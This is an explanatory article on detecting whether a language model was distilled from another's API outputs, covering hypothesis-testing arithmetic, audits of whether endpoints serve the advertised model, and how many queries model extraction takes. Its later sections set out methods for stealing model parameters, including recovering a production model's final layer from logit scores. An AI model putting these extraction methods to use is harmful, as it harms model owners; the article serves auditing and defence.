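# Detecting Model Distillation from API Outputs, and How Many Queries It Takes

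## What copying a model through its API involves, and where it can be detected

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *LLM security risks / detection* (Iyyer, 2024) traces it to work by Bucila and colleagues in 2006 and Hinton and colleagues in 2015, who trained small models to mimic the predictions of much larger ones. Google researchers designed the 2015 version for image and speech recognition (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). The technique has become simpler with language models. A developer prompts one model, saves the text it writes, and trains another model on that text.

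The developer can do this without a copy of the teacher, using only its API (application programming interface), the paid interface through which software sends requests to a commercial model. One request and its response make up one query, which companies often call an exchange.

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure formally. A copier starts with a base model S₀ and N prompts, sends each prompt xᵢ to the teacher T, and stores the response yᵢ = T(xᵢ). The copier then fine-tunes S₀ on the stored pairs, continuing its training on this smaller set, to produce the student S. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, to lower the average of −log P(yᵢ | xᵢ). Here P is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's whole response, computed token by token (a token is usually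 a word or part of a word). For example, a developer who wants a small model that explains tax forms might send 50,000 questions about them, store the answers and train on the pairs.

Besides the teacher's answers, a student can learn from the teacher's judgments about which answers are better and why, as OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* notes. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes copiers who used its model Claude to grade other models' work. A student trained only on the teacher's scores has not been trained on the teacher's prose, so a test that looks for the teacher's writing style in the student will find less evidence. Rawat and colleagues restrict their method to the simpler case of one teacher whose text the student imitates in its last stage of training.

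### Ordinary practice and forbidden practice

Most distillation is unremarkable. Large models are expensive to run, so companies train cheaper ones on their outputs. According to Toner, Google made its Gemini Flash models this way from larger Gemini models. CNAS (2026) notes that OpenAI offers its business customers tools for distillation. Developers also distill models made by others. According to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nvidia's latest Nemotron models were in large part distilled from Chinese models with downloadable parameters, and the research institute Ai2 distilled its Olmo models from a mix of open and closed models. The article calls the use of closed APIs for this purpose a long-standing grey area.

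Distillation is unauthorised when the teacher model's owner forbids it, and owners mostly forbid it to competitors. Their commercial reason, as Anthropic puts it, is that a rival acquires capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them. They also cite safety, because a student model may pick up dangerous skills without the teacher's safeguards. The companies making both arguments have money at stake. Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, told the Senate committee that distillation cannot steal an entire model and that it is unclear from public information how important it is to Chinese developers. She described unauthorised distillation as a breach of the terms of service, which makes it a matter of contract.

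Those terms are getting more specific. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) have an effective date of 20 November 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026) reports that the policies bar using OpenAI's models to produce training data, scores, rankings or corrections for a competing model. The ban covers anyone who collects this material, commissions its collection, or acts for someone else without training a model themselves.

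### Three aims, three very different bills

How many queries a copier needs depends first on the copier's goal. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the possible goals of copying a classifier, a model that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to an input. These distinctions carry over reasonably well to language models.

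The most ambitious goal in copying a model is to recover the teacher's exact parameters. No number of queries can achieve this from outputs alone, because countless settings of the parameters produce the same outputs. For example, in a ReLU network, a common type, each unit passes on a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. Doubling the weight into a unit and halving the weight out of it leaves the result unchanged. An input of 1 gives 6 with weights of 2 and 3, and also with weights of 4 and 1.5.

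Queries can in principle produce a copy that gives the same output as the teacher on every possible input, which Jagielski and colleagues call functional equivalence, but there is no general limit on how many queries this can take. They constructed two-layer networks, 3k units wide, that return zero on almost all inputs, so the copier has to find the tiny region where the output is not zero. If each input feature can take p values, finding it takes on the order of pᵏ queries. For 8-bit pixels (p = 256) and a network only 30 units wide (k = 10), that is about 10²⁴ queries. These networks are a worst case, and the same paper describes extracting two-layer networks directly under more favorable assumptions and with very precise numerical outputs, so pᵏ should not be taken as an estimate of the queries needed to copy a chatbot.

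A weaker version of this aim is fidelity, which means agreement only on inputs of a chosen kind, such as typical user questions. Fidelity is much easier to achieve, but perfect fidelity is still difficult. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the copier had all the training data and training settings and reached at most 93.4% fidelity.

A copier who wants only one skill has far less to do. The student must answer correctly on some task, but it need not reproduce the teacher's mistakes. CNAS explains that a developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often, and Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* lists mathematical reasoning and coding among the usual targets. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 ranged from about 150,000 to over 13 million exchanges each. The copiers may have collected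 more or less than they needed, but these counts are about seventeen orders of magnitude below the worst case for functional equivalence.

The aim of copying also affects how much evidence it leaves. When two models make the same odd mistakes, coincidence is an unlikely explanation, and a high-fidelity copy shares many such mistakes with its teacher. A student that copied one skill and then improved it with other data may share fewer, because it may have learned to correct some of its teacher's mistakes.

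### What the API returns, and who sees what

Every language model API returns the final text, and some also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to particular tokens. Log-probabilities provide more information per query than text. If a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra", the text shows only that choice, while log-probabilities could show that the model gave Canberra 97% and Sydney 2%. Classic distillation trained the student model on the full set of these probabilities. By 2024, according to Iyyer, users of commercial APIs generally had no access to the full set, or to the model's internal states or size.

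Reasoning traces and tool calls have also become important outputs. A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its final answer, and a provider may return it in full, in summary or not at all. Tool calls are the instructions a model sends to other software, for example to run a program or search a database, and a student model can learn from them how the teacher carries out a long task. OpenAI says that users of its models normally see the final response, the tool interactions and a summary of the reasoning. Hiding the full trace deprives copiers of some of the most useful training material, and they have tried to recover it.

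The provider can log prompts and responses, along with account data such as network addresses, request metadata, payment methods and the timing of requests. Anthropic used signals like these to group accounts and attribute them to particular companies. But the provider cannot see what the responses will be used for. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, stresses that each collection method it describes also has benign uses. For example, someone who requests step-by-step solutions to 5,000 physics problems may be training a student model or writing a textbook.

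An outside auditor has no logs, but has some access to the suspect model and can usually query the alleged teacher like any other customer. Detection methods differ in how much access to the suspect they need. Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, assume that the auditor has the suspect's parameters. Rawat and colleagues need the probabilities that the suspect assigns to chosen pieces of text. The method in *Watermark Basins* (2026) works with API access alone, but only if the teacher's owner has already added a watermark to the teacher's outputs, which is a statistical bias that a holder of the secret key can test for.

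### Two places to look

The copier trains the student on the teacher's outputs using its own machines, where neither the provider nor the auditor can watch. They therefore have to look for evidence of copying in the API traffic before training or in the student model afterward.

A test on query traffic checks whether accounts are collecting outputs the way someone assembling training data would, while a test on the finished student checks whether it learned from a particular teacher's outputs. A positive result on one test does not imply a positive result on the other, though people often confuse the two.

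Even if the provider is right that a group of accounts was harvesting outputs, the collectors may have thrown the data away, filtered most of it out, or used it to train an experimental model that they never released. They may also have failed to get the data they wanted. OpenAI counted 16,000 requests with an extraction pattern in one campaign of July 2026, but Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that these were attempts, "not necessarily successful".

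A student model can learn from a teacher even if the student's developer never queried that teacher. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports a trade in logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts. Datasets of model outputs also circulate, and s1.1-32B, one of the students that Rawat and colleagues examined, learned from datasets generated by DeepSeek-R1. A student may also train on the outputs of another model that itself trained on the teacher's outputs. In all these cases, the provider could search its logs for the student's developer and find nothing, yet an auditor's finding that the student learned from the teacher would still be correct.

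A provider can examine API traffic while the outputs are still being collected, and Anthropic says it detected one campaign before the company behind it had released the model it was training. A test on the student is possible only once the student exists, but then anyone with sufficient access can run it and others can repeat it. Showing that a particular company collected particular outputs and trained a particular model on them requires evidence from both the traffic and the student, and something that links the two. Public accusations often lack most of this evidence. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* noted that nobody had independently published logs, account records or training data behind the latest claims, and that similar outputs do not by themselves establish training.

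### The vocabulary of a test

The evidence in both places is statistical, and the terms for judging it are the same as for testing whether a coin is fair. Suppose two colleagues toss a coin every day to decide who buys the coffee, and the one who always calls tails starts to wonder whether the coin favors heads. The null hypothesis is the innocent explanation, that the coin is fair. Before she starts counting, she decides to complain if heads comes up at least 15 times in 20 tosses.

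A fair coin does that about 2.1% of the time, so this is her false positive rate, the probability that she would call a fair coin weighted. If the coin is weighted to land heads 75% of the time, her rule detects it with a probability of about 62%. This probability is the power of the test, and it depends on how heavily the coin is weighted. If she required 16 heads instead, the false positive rate would fall to 0.6%, but the power would also fall, to about 41%. She would need more than 20 tosses to improve both.

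Say she counts 16 heads. The p-value is the probability that a fair coin would give a result at least this extreme, which here is 0.6%. It is not the probability that the coin is fair. If only one coin in a thousand is weighted, most of the coins that fail her test will be fair.

For query traffic, the null hypothesis is that the account holders are not collecting training data. For a finished student model, it is that the developer trained the model without the teacher's outputs. Unlike with a fair coin, the tester doesn't know in advance how a model trained without those outputs behaves, and has to find out from examples.

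Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, do this by training shadow models, whose training data they control. Some learn from the teacher's reasoning traces and others only from reference answers, and the suspect's p-value is computed by comparing it with these models. The test reached a power of 1.0, meaning it detected every distilled suspect, at a significance level of 0.02 (the false positive rate the tester accepts in advance). However, the study was small and preliminary, with one teacher and one type of suspect. Its null hypothesis is also narrow, because a suspect that learned from a third model's reasoning traces has not copied this teacher but resembles neither group of shadow models.

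Rawat and colleagues measured a related difficulty. They removed the true teacher from their list of candidates, so naming any model as the teacher would be a false accusation. They made no false accusations in 19 cases when they set their accusation threshold using other students of the same teacher, but made five when they used only students of other teachers.

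## How many observations it takes to tell two models apart

Testing a suspected student is like testing the coffee coin, but the difference is usually much smaller than 50% versus 75%. Suppose an auditor notices that a teacher often ends its answers with an offer of further help. Independently trained models do this in 50% of their answers, and students of this teacher do it in 55%. The auditor wants to accuse at most 1% of independent models and detect 95% of students. A test with the number of answers fixed in advance needs about 1,570. A sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, needs about 830 on average when the suspect is a student.

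Both figures come from a few lines of arithmetic, which also shows what makes a test require many queries. The figures hold only if the 50% and 55% are correct and the answers are independent. Auditors often can't be sure of either condition.

### What one answer is worth

The suspect model ends an answer with an offer of help with probability 0.55 if it is a student and 0.50 if it is independent. The likelihood ratio is the student probability divided by the independent one, which is 0.55/0.50, or 1.1, for an answer with the offer and 0.45/0.50, or 0.9, for an answer without it. When answers are independent of one another, their ratios multiply. If 12 of 20 answers contain the offer, the combined ratio is 1.1¹² × 0.9⁸, about 1.35, so these answers are only slightly more probable from a student than from an independent model.

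Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, among all tests with a given false positive rate, the most powerful is the one that flags a model when the likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold. In this example the ratio rises with each additional offer of help, so the best test is to count the offers and flag the model if the count exceeds a certain number.

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. Each answer with the offer adds ln 1.1, or about 0.095, to the running total, and each answer without it subtracts about 0.105. If the suspect is a student, the average change per answer is

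0.55 × 0.0953 − 0.45 × 0.1054 ≈ 0.0050.

This average is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence of the student's distribution P₁ from the independent model's distribution P₀. It is written D(P₁‖P₀) and equals the sum of P₁(x) ln[P₁(x)/P₀(x)] over all possible outcomes x. A value of 0.005 means that one answer provides very little evidence. Each answer raises or lowers the likelihood ratio by 10%, but these changes largely cancel out, so the ratio grows by only about half a percent per answer on average. After 1,000 answers from a student, however, the logarithm of the ratio is around 5 and the ratio is around 150.

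### Fixing the number of answers in advance

To find the sample size, the auditor has to leave enough room between two bell curves. In n answers, an independent model produces n/2 offers of help on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5√n. A student produces 0.55n on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.497√n. For a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold must be 2.33 standard deviations above the independent model's average. For 95% power, it must be 1.64 standard deviations below the student's average. The gap between the averages, 0.05n, therefore has to equal

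2.33 × 0.5√n + 1.64 × 0.497√n ≈ 1.98√n.

Solving this gives √n ≈ 39.6 and n ≈ 1,570. The auditor accuses the model of distillation if at least 832 of the 1,570 answers contain the offer. An independent model would make the offer in 785 answers on average, and a student in about 864.

The KL divergence, D, gives a quicker estimate. TU Berlin's *Applications to Error Probability Analysis* explains that, by Stein's lemma, D is the fastest exponential rate at which one kind of error can shrink while the other stays below a fixed limit. So at a fixed power, the lowest achievable false positive rate after n observations falls roughly like e^(−nD). Setting this equal to 1% gives n = ln(100)/D, or about 920 observations.

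That is well short of 1,570, because Stein's lemma describes what happens as n grows without limit. In smaller samples chance matters more. Some students will happen to offer help less often than usual, and a test with 95% power has to detect most of those too. At a false positive rate of one in a million, the lemma gives about 2,760 and the bell-curve calculation about 4,080, a proportionally smaller but still large gap. For a real test with a fixed sample, ln(1/α)/D, where α is the false positive rate, is an optimistic first guess.

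### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

A test with a fixed sample size wastes answers on easy cases. If the first 600 answers strongly favor one hypothesis, the remaining 970 are unlikely to change the verdict. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) presents a test that updates the likelihood ratio after every observation and stops when the ratio crosses one of two boundaries. In the example, the auditor accuses the suspect when the ratio reaches 95 and clears the suspect when it falls to about 1/20.

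The upper boundary is the power divided by the false positive rate, 0.95/0.01 = 95. A record with a ratio of 95 is 95 times as probable from a student as from an independent model, so if 95% of students eventually produce such a record, only about 1% of independent models will. The lower boundary is the probability of missing a student divided by the probability of correctly clearing an independent model, 0.05/0.99.

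The expected number of answers is the logarithm's average final value divided by the average amount each answer adds to it. For a student, the logarithm ends near ln 95 = 4.55 with a probability of 95% and near ln(1/20), about −2.99, with a probability of 5%. Its average final value is 0.95 × 4.55 − 0.05 × 2.99, or about 4.18. Each answer adds 0.0050 on average, so the test takes about 4.18/0.0050, or roughly 830 answers. To detect practically every student, the test needs about ln(1/α)/D answers on average, which is 920.

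When the suspect model is independent, the test ends even sooner, after about 580 answers on average, because the boundary for clearing a suspect is closer. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential analysis* calls the saving in the average number of observations considerable when the observations are independent and both hypotheses are simple (each a single, fully specified distribution).

The saving is an average, and an individual test can run past 1,570 answers. If the suspect's true rate is 52.5%, halfway between the two hypotheses, the expected length rises to about 1,350. The auditor also has to set the boundaries before starting. Rerunning the fixed test until it gives a significant result is a different procedure with a much higher false positive rate, because each rerun is another chance to wrongly flag an independent model.

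### Small differences cost more than strict standards

An auditor whose finding might ruin a company's reputation could reasonably want a false positive rate far below 1%. Lowering the rate that far takes fairly few additional observations, but detecting a smaller difference between the models takes many.

| Rate in independent model and student | False positive rate | Answers, fixed test | Average answers from a student, sequential test |
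|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | 1% | 1,570 | 830 |
| 50% and 55% | one in a million | 4,080 | 2,580 |
| 50% and 52.5% | 1% | 6,300 | 3,340 |
| 50% and 50.5% | 1% | 158,000 | 83,500 |

*All rows assume 95% power. The figures are rounded and use the approximations described above.*

Making the allowed false positive rate 10,000 times stricter multiplies the fixed sample size by only 2.6, because the rate enters the calculation through its logarithm. Halving δ, the difference between the two models' rates, multiplies the sample size by four, because the KL divergence depends on the square of δ. For rates near 50%, the divergence is about 2δ², so a difference one tenth as large needs about 100 times as many answers.

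The number of answers needed also depends on how common the trait is. Suppose an odd misspelling appears in 1% of an independent model's answers and 6% of a student's. The difference is still five percentage points, but fewer than 200 answers are enough for the same error rates. Seeing the misspelling ten times when about two are expected is strong evidence, while seeing ten extra offers of help when about a hundred are expected could easily be chance. An auditor will usually gain more by searching for a distinctive trait than by collecting more answers about a common one.

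### When nobody knows which trait to count

So far the auditor has known which trait to look for. Without one in mind, the auditor could try to compare everything the two models might write. Theoretical computer scientists call the basic version of this problem identity testing. In *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* (2017), the tester knows one distribution q over a set of k outcomes and can draw samples from an unknown distribution p. The tester must decide, with an error probability of at most δ, whether p equals q or differs from it by at least ε in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to the same set of outcomes.

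Learning all of p and comparing it with q takes on the order of k/ε² samples. Testing takes fewer samples because it only has to detect a difference, not locate it. *Testing Identity of Structured Distributions* (2014) gives a tight bound on the order of √k/ε². With a million outcomes and ε = 0.1, testing takes about 100,000 samples and learning takes about 100 million, ignoring constant factors.

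The square root comes from the number of draws needed to see repeats, as a lottery example shows. A fair lottery draws from a million equally likely ticket numbers and returns each number to the drum after it is drawn. A rigged one never draws half of them, and nobody knows which half. A hundred draws from either lottery will almost certainly all be different. Draws without repeats look the same from both lotteries, so only repeats can distinguish them. After 5,000 draws, the fair lottery will have produced about 12 matching pairs and the rigged one about 25. *Testing probability distributions using conditional samples* (2012) uses essentially this argument to show that testers need on the order of √k samples even for large differences. Learning which tickets are missing would take at least on the order of a million draws.

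The number of samples needed rises again if the tester knows both distributions only through samples, as an auditor comparing two closed models does. *Faster Algorithms for Testing under Conditional Sampling* (2015) gives this number, up to a constant factor, as the larger of k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and √k/ε², which comes to about 215,000 in the example with a million outcomes.

These bounds are too large to be useful for whole texts. A model with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, as Llama 3 has, can in principle write 128,256⁵⁰ different texts of 50 tokens, or about 10²⁵⁵. The square root of that number is about 10¹²⁸, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, and each extra token multiplies it by about 358. Learning the distribution would take even more observations.

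Practical tests avoid this problem by assuming that model outputs have structure. Real models give almost all of their probability to a tiny fraction of possible texts, and differences between models tend to show up in features that recur, such as the first word. An auditor who measures a few such features needs relatively few observations, as in the 50% and 55% example, but cannot detect a difference that leaves those features unchanged.

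The auditor also has to decide how often to repeat each prompt. A model has a different distribution of answers for every prompt, so sending 1,000 prompts once each gives one sample from each of 1,000 distributions. *Testing with Non-identically Distributed Samples* (2023) proves that with one sample from each, no test of the average of k/2 or fewer distributions over k outcomes is reliable, even when the difference is large. With two samples from each, the square-root saving returns. This worst-case result assumes a tester who knows nothing about the individual distributions. A tester who can run one of the models privately knows much more and can manage with one answer per prompt.

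### Checking which model an API serves

In the simplest real version of the problem, which doesn't involve distillation, a customer wants to know whether a company's API is really serving the model it advertises, and that model's parameters are downloadable. The company could save money by quantizing the model (storing its parameters at lower numerical precision) or by sending some requests to a cheaper one. The customer can download the genuine model and compare its outputs with the API's.

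Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) turned this into a formal statistical test in *Model Equality Testing*. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the API and from the genuine model, and measures the similarity of any two answers to a prompt by counting the positions where their tokens match. "The bank was founded" and "The bank was established" match at three positions out of four, if each word is one token. The test compares the average similarity between API answers and genuine answers with the average similarity within each group. If both groups come from the same model, these averages should differ only by chance. The auditor can estimate how large chance differences are by repeatedly shuffling the labels "API" and "genuine" and recalculating the result.

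In their simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, with answers of up to 50 tokens and an average of ten answers per prompt from each side. At a false positive rate of 5%, the test detected quantized and watermarked versions with a median power of 77.4%. By the earlier arithmetic, comparing 250 answers from each side on a single trait would give about the same power if the trait appeared in 50% of one model's answers and 61% of the other's. This is far fewer than 10¹²⁸ samples, so the assumption of structure evidently works.

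The results varied widely around the median. With Llama-3 8B, the test detected the watermarked version every time and an 8-bit version 79% of the time. With Gemma-2 9B, it flagged the 8-bit version 6% of the time, the same rate as for the unaltered model. The test can also miss some differences at any sample size. If two models have the same token frequencies at each position but combine the tokens differently, its similarity measure would treat them as identical.

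Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints, each a particular company's service for a particular model, in the summer of 2024. They flagged 11, for less than a dollar per audit. Some endpoints were as far from the genuine model as a completely different model would be. A flag did not prove dishonesty, since a wrong setting or an undisclosed optimization could also trigger a flag.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, reduced the number of API answers to one per prompt by doing more computation on the auditor's own computer. For each of 100 prompts, they collected one answer from the API and 100 from the genuine model. They scored each answer by the average log-rank of its tokens in the genuine model's list of likely next tokens. If the API serves the genuine model, its answer is equally likely to take any place when ranked by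 score against the 100 local answers. Its ranks across many prompts should therefore be evenly distributed, which a standard statistical test checks.

Averaged over all substitution rates, from none of the requests to all of them, the test's power was between 39% and 64% against 4-bit versions of three models and between 5% and 13% against 8-bit versions. The test was set to flag 5% of honest endpoints, so at the lowest of these figures it flagged dishonest endpoints about as often as honest ones.

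A provider that replaces only a few answers is harder to catch. If a substitute model shows a trait in 55% of its answers, compared with 50% for the genuine model, but handles only 10% of requests, the overall rate is 50.5%. The auditor then needs 158,000 answers, as in the last row of the table above. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that avoids this by looking for individual answers that the genuine model would hardly ever write. As with the rare misspelling, a small sample is enough to detect these.

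*API-TAIL* describes a three-step test. First, the auditor runs the genuine model on each answer and calculates how much more surprising the answer's tokens are to the model than its own text would be on average. Second, the auditor adjusts for temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. A provider's choice of temperature makes all its answers more or less surprising together, so the auditor finds the temperature at which the average excess is closest to zero. Finally, the auditor counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising, and flags the endpoint if there are too many. The limit was between five and eight out of 200 answers in the four combinations of model and request type that the developers tested.

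With 200 requests and one answer per prompt, the test detected 10% substitution with a power of at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. For each of 26 ordinary honest endpoints, it raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of repeated audits. When the substitute was an earlier release of the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, the power for long answers was 69% with one provider's deployment and zero with the developer's own. An audit of 200 requests with 10% substitution contains only about 20 substituted answers, and if few of them look strange, the number of strange answers stays within the test's limit.

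| Test | What the auditor needs besides API text | API answers | Power | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Text from the genuine model | 250, about 10 per prompt | Median 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions | 4% to 7%, with a target of 5% |
| Zhu and colleagues | The genuine model's parameters | 100, one per prompt | 39% to 64% against 4-bit versions, 5% to 13% against 8-bit versions, averaged over substitution rates | 6% to 9% for the same model on different hardware, with a target of 5% |
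| *API-TAIL* | The genuine model's parameters and a range of honest settings | 200, one per prompt | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, with 10% substitution | At most 6.9% on 26 endpoints, with a limit of 10% |

The power figures come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the tests. The API-TAIL paper compared the three tests directly and reported that adapted versions of the other two had no power against 10% substitution with 200 requests. However, the comparison required all three to tolerate the same wide range of honest settings, which only API-TAIL was designed to do. An independent comparison would be more convincing. Still, it seems clear that telling a known model from an impostor takes hundreds of answers and usually costs less than a dollar, as long as the two differ noticeably.

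### What the arithmetic assumes

All these sample sizes depend on the auditor knowing how an innocent suspect behaves. If independent models really offer further help 52% of the time instead of 50%, the fixed test with 1,570 answers will accuse about 22% of them instead of 1%. The stricter test's false positive rate will rise from one in a million to about 1.4%, roughly 14,000 times what the auditor intended. A few extra answers are enough to meet a stricter standard only when the null hypothesis is accurate. When it is inaccurate, collecting more answers makes the problem worse, because the test becomes better at detecting the auditor's error.

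The auditor can estimate the innocent rate from a reference model instead of assuming it, but this takes more answers. The auditor needs about 3,140 answers from each model to distinguish 55% from a measured 50% at the same error rates. The estimate is valid only for the prompts and settings that produced it.

Very small changes to a prompt can change how often a model gives a particular answer. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great, using two wordings that most people would consider equivalent. The model answered yes about 87.0% of the time to one and 94.8% to the other. This difference within a single model is larger than the five points in the running example. An auditor who used one wording for the suspect and the other for the reference would find a highly significant difference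 that had nothing to do with training.

Formatting can have the same effect. Zhu and colleagues found that the test based on matching positions rejected one provider's version of Mistral 7B every time, because the provider's software left out the space at the start of each answer. Once they restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

Decoding settings, which control how a model turns its probabilities into text, are a more common source of trouble. Customers often don't know whether a provider has chosen its own temperature, added standing instructions to every prompt, or applied penalties that discourage repetition. API-TAIL accounts for this by generating answers under 16 to 19 honest configurations and setting its limit high enough for all of them. Without the penalty configurations, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits that used short answers. An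 endpoint that openly added its own instructions failed most of the time anyway.

Statisticians call a null hypothesis like this composite, because it contains many innocent distributions instead of one. The relevant false positive rate is then the highest rate for any distribution in the set, which Acharyya and colleagues define as the size of the test. A larger set protects more innocent models from false accusation but makes students harder to detect, because the auditor has to distinguish a student from the innocent model that most resembles it. *A doubly composite Chernoff–Stein lemma and its applications* (2025) extends Stein's lemma to cases where both hypotheses are sets of distributions. The auditor still has to decide which distributions belong in each set.

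The answers also have to be independent, and repeating prompts can undermine this. Suppose the auditor gets the 1,570 answers by sending 157 randomly chosen prompts ten times each. Some prompts invite an offer of help and others don't, so answers to the same prompt tend to agree. If their correlation is 0.1, the false positive rate rises from 1% to about 4%, because the sample contains less information than its size suggests. Measuring the reference model on the same prompts and comparing prompt by prompt largely removes this problem. The comparison doesn't help if the API stores answers and returns them for similar questions, because ten copies of a stored answer count as only one observation. One provider in the audit by Gao and colleagues said its service reused answers this way.

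### Why a student is harder to recognize

The null hypothesis in an API audit is that the endpoint behaves just like the genuine model, which the auditor can run for comparison. A student should behave differently from its teacher because it started from different parameters, usually has a different size, and also learned from other data. A model equality test would reject equality between student and teacher, but it would also reject equality between the teacher and a model that had never seen the teacher's outputs.

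Comparing the suspect with its own earlier checkpoint doesn't solve the problem either. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples and detected the change with more than 50% power after 42 training steps. This worked even when they trained the model on code and tested it on continuing Wikipedia articles. The test can therefore show that somebody trained the model further, but any training would produce that result, including training on textbooks or on text the developer's staff wrote.

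An auditor looking for distillation has to show that the suspect moved toward one particular teacher, and by more than it would have without that teacher's outputs. The null hypothesis therefore has to cover every model the developer might have built honestly. API-TAIL's developers could generate answers under every honest configuration on their list, but nobody can do this for every honest way of training a model. Chen and Du's shadow models and Rawat and colleagues' reference models are only samples of the models that honest training could produce. Rawat and colleagues made false accusations after changing their calibration models, which shows how much the result depends on which samples an auditor has.

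Independent models therefore count as observations, not just the suspect's answers. Thousands of answers from one suspect can establish precisely that it offers further help 55% of the time, but they don't show how much independent models differ from each other. Suppose that independent models average 50%, with a standard deviation of three percentage points between models. About 5% of these innocent models will then have a rate above 55%, and they would look at least as guilty as the suspect however many answers the auditor collected from it.

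To lower that figure, the auditor needs a trait that varies less among independent models, or several traits that don't vary together. Estimating the figure at all requires more models. If the auditor ranks the suspect among independent models and assumes nothing about their distribution, the smallest possible p-value with 19 of them is 1 in 20. Reaching 1 in 100 requires at least 99, each trained without the teacher's outputs and otherwise comparable to the suspect.

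## How many queries copying takes

The number of queries needed to copy a model varies enormously with the copier's aim. A copier can recover every parameter of a simple classifier with 100 inputs from 101 queries. Recovering one layer of an old commercial language model took researchers up to 20 million queries. No known method can recover all the parameters of a large language model, and doing so would take at least tens of millions of long answers. However, training on just 1,000 well-chosen answers nearly doubled one student model's score on a mathematics competition.

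### Solving for the parameters

Exact recovery is easiest when each answer gives the copier an equation. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) studied cloud services that trained simple models for customers and sold predictions from them. Their clearest case is logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the sum into a probability P. The conversion can be reversed because ln[P/(1 − P)] equals the sum.

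Suppose a lender's model has two inputs, income and debt. With both inputs at zero, the API returns a probability of 26.9%, so the sum is −1 and b = −1. Setting income to 1 gives 73.1%, a sum of +1, so the weight on income is 2. Setting debt to 1 instead gives 1.8%, a sum of −4, so the weight on debt is −3. The copier now has b and both weights, and can reproduce the model after three queries.

A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough if none of the answers follows from the others. Different weights always give different probabilities here, so there is none of the ambiguity that prevents exact recovery of a ReLU network. In Tramèr and colleagues' tests, extraction took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. The number doesn't depend on how much data the owner used, so the same three queries would copy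 the two-input model even if a lender had trained it on a million loans.

The method works because the API returns precise probabilities. A copier who sees only a label such as "approve" learns only which side of a boundary the input falls on. Without probabilities, copying some types of model took up to 100 times as many queries, and the copy was a close match instead of an exact one.

### One layer of a language model

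Eight years later, researchers used a similar argument on commercial language models. In its last step, a language model multiplies its hidden state, a list of h numbers, by a fixed matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities. Because the vocabulary is much larger than h, the logits can't vary independently.

For example, if the hidden state has two numbers and the vocabulary has five tokens, every list of five scores is a mixture of the same two patterns. Once a copier has collected two lists that aren't multiples of each other, it can write every later list as a combination of them. The rank of a collection is the size of the largest group of its lists in which no list is a combination of the others. As the copier collects more lists, the rank stops growing when it reaches h, the number of values in the hidden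 state.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) first checked this on models with public parameters. For Pythia-1.4B, which has a hidden dimension of 2,048, the rank stopped growing after slightly more than 2,048 queries. The collected lists also reveal the last matrix, except for an unknown h × h transformation that no set of outputs can determine.

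Commercial APIs did not return complete lists of scores, so copying took many more queries. The method could obtain about four scores per query. OpenAI's ada model had a hidden dimension of 1,024 and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so filling in 1,024 lists takes about 1,024 × 50,000 / 4, or 13 million queries. Carlini and colleagues reported using fewer than 20 million, at a cost of about $4. Finding only the hidden dimension took fewer than 2 million queries and cost $1, because it requires scores for only part of the vocabulary.

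"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" reports the hidden dimensions of two versions of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI confirmed. It estimates that recovering the full last layer would take up to 400 million queries per version and cost $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other, but the researchers did not attempt it. By comparison, the largest distillation campaign that Anthropic reported in February 2026 had about 13 million exchanges.

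Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. After Carlini and colleagues disclosed their method, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. Later research has sought ways to protect APIs that still return scores. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026), for example, proposes altering the scores slightly so that their rank no longer reveals the hidden dimension.

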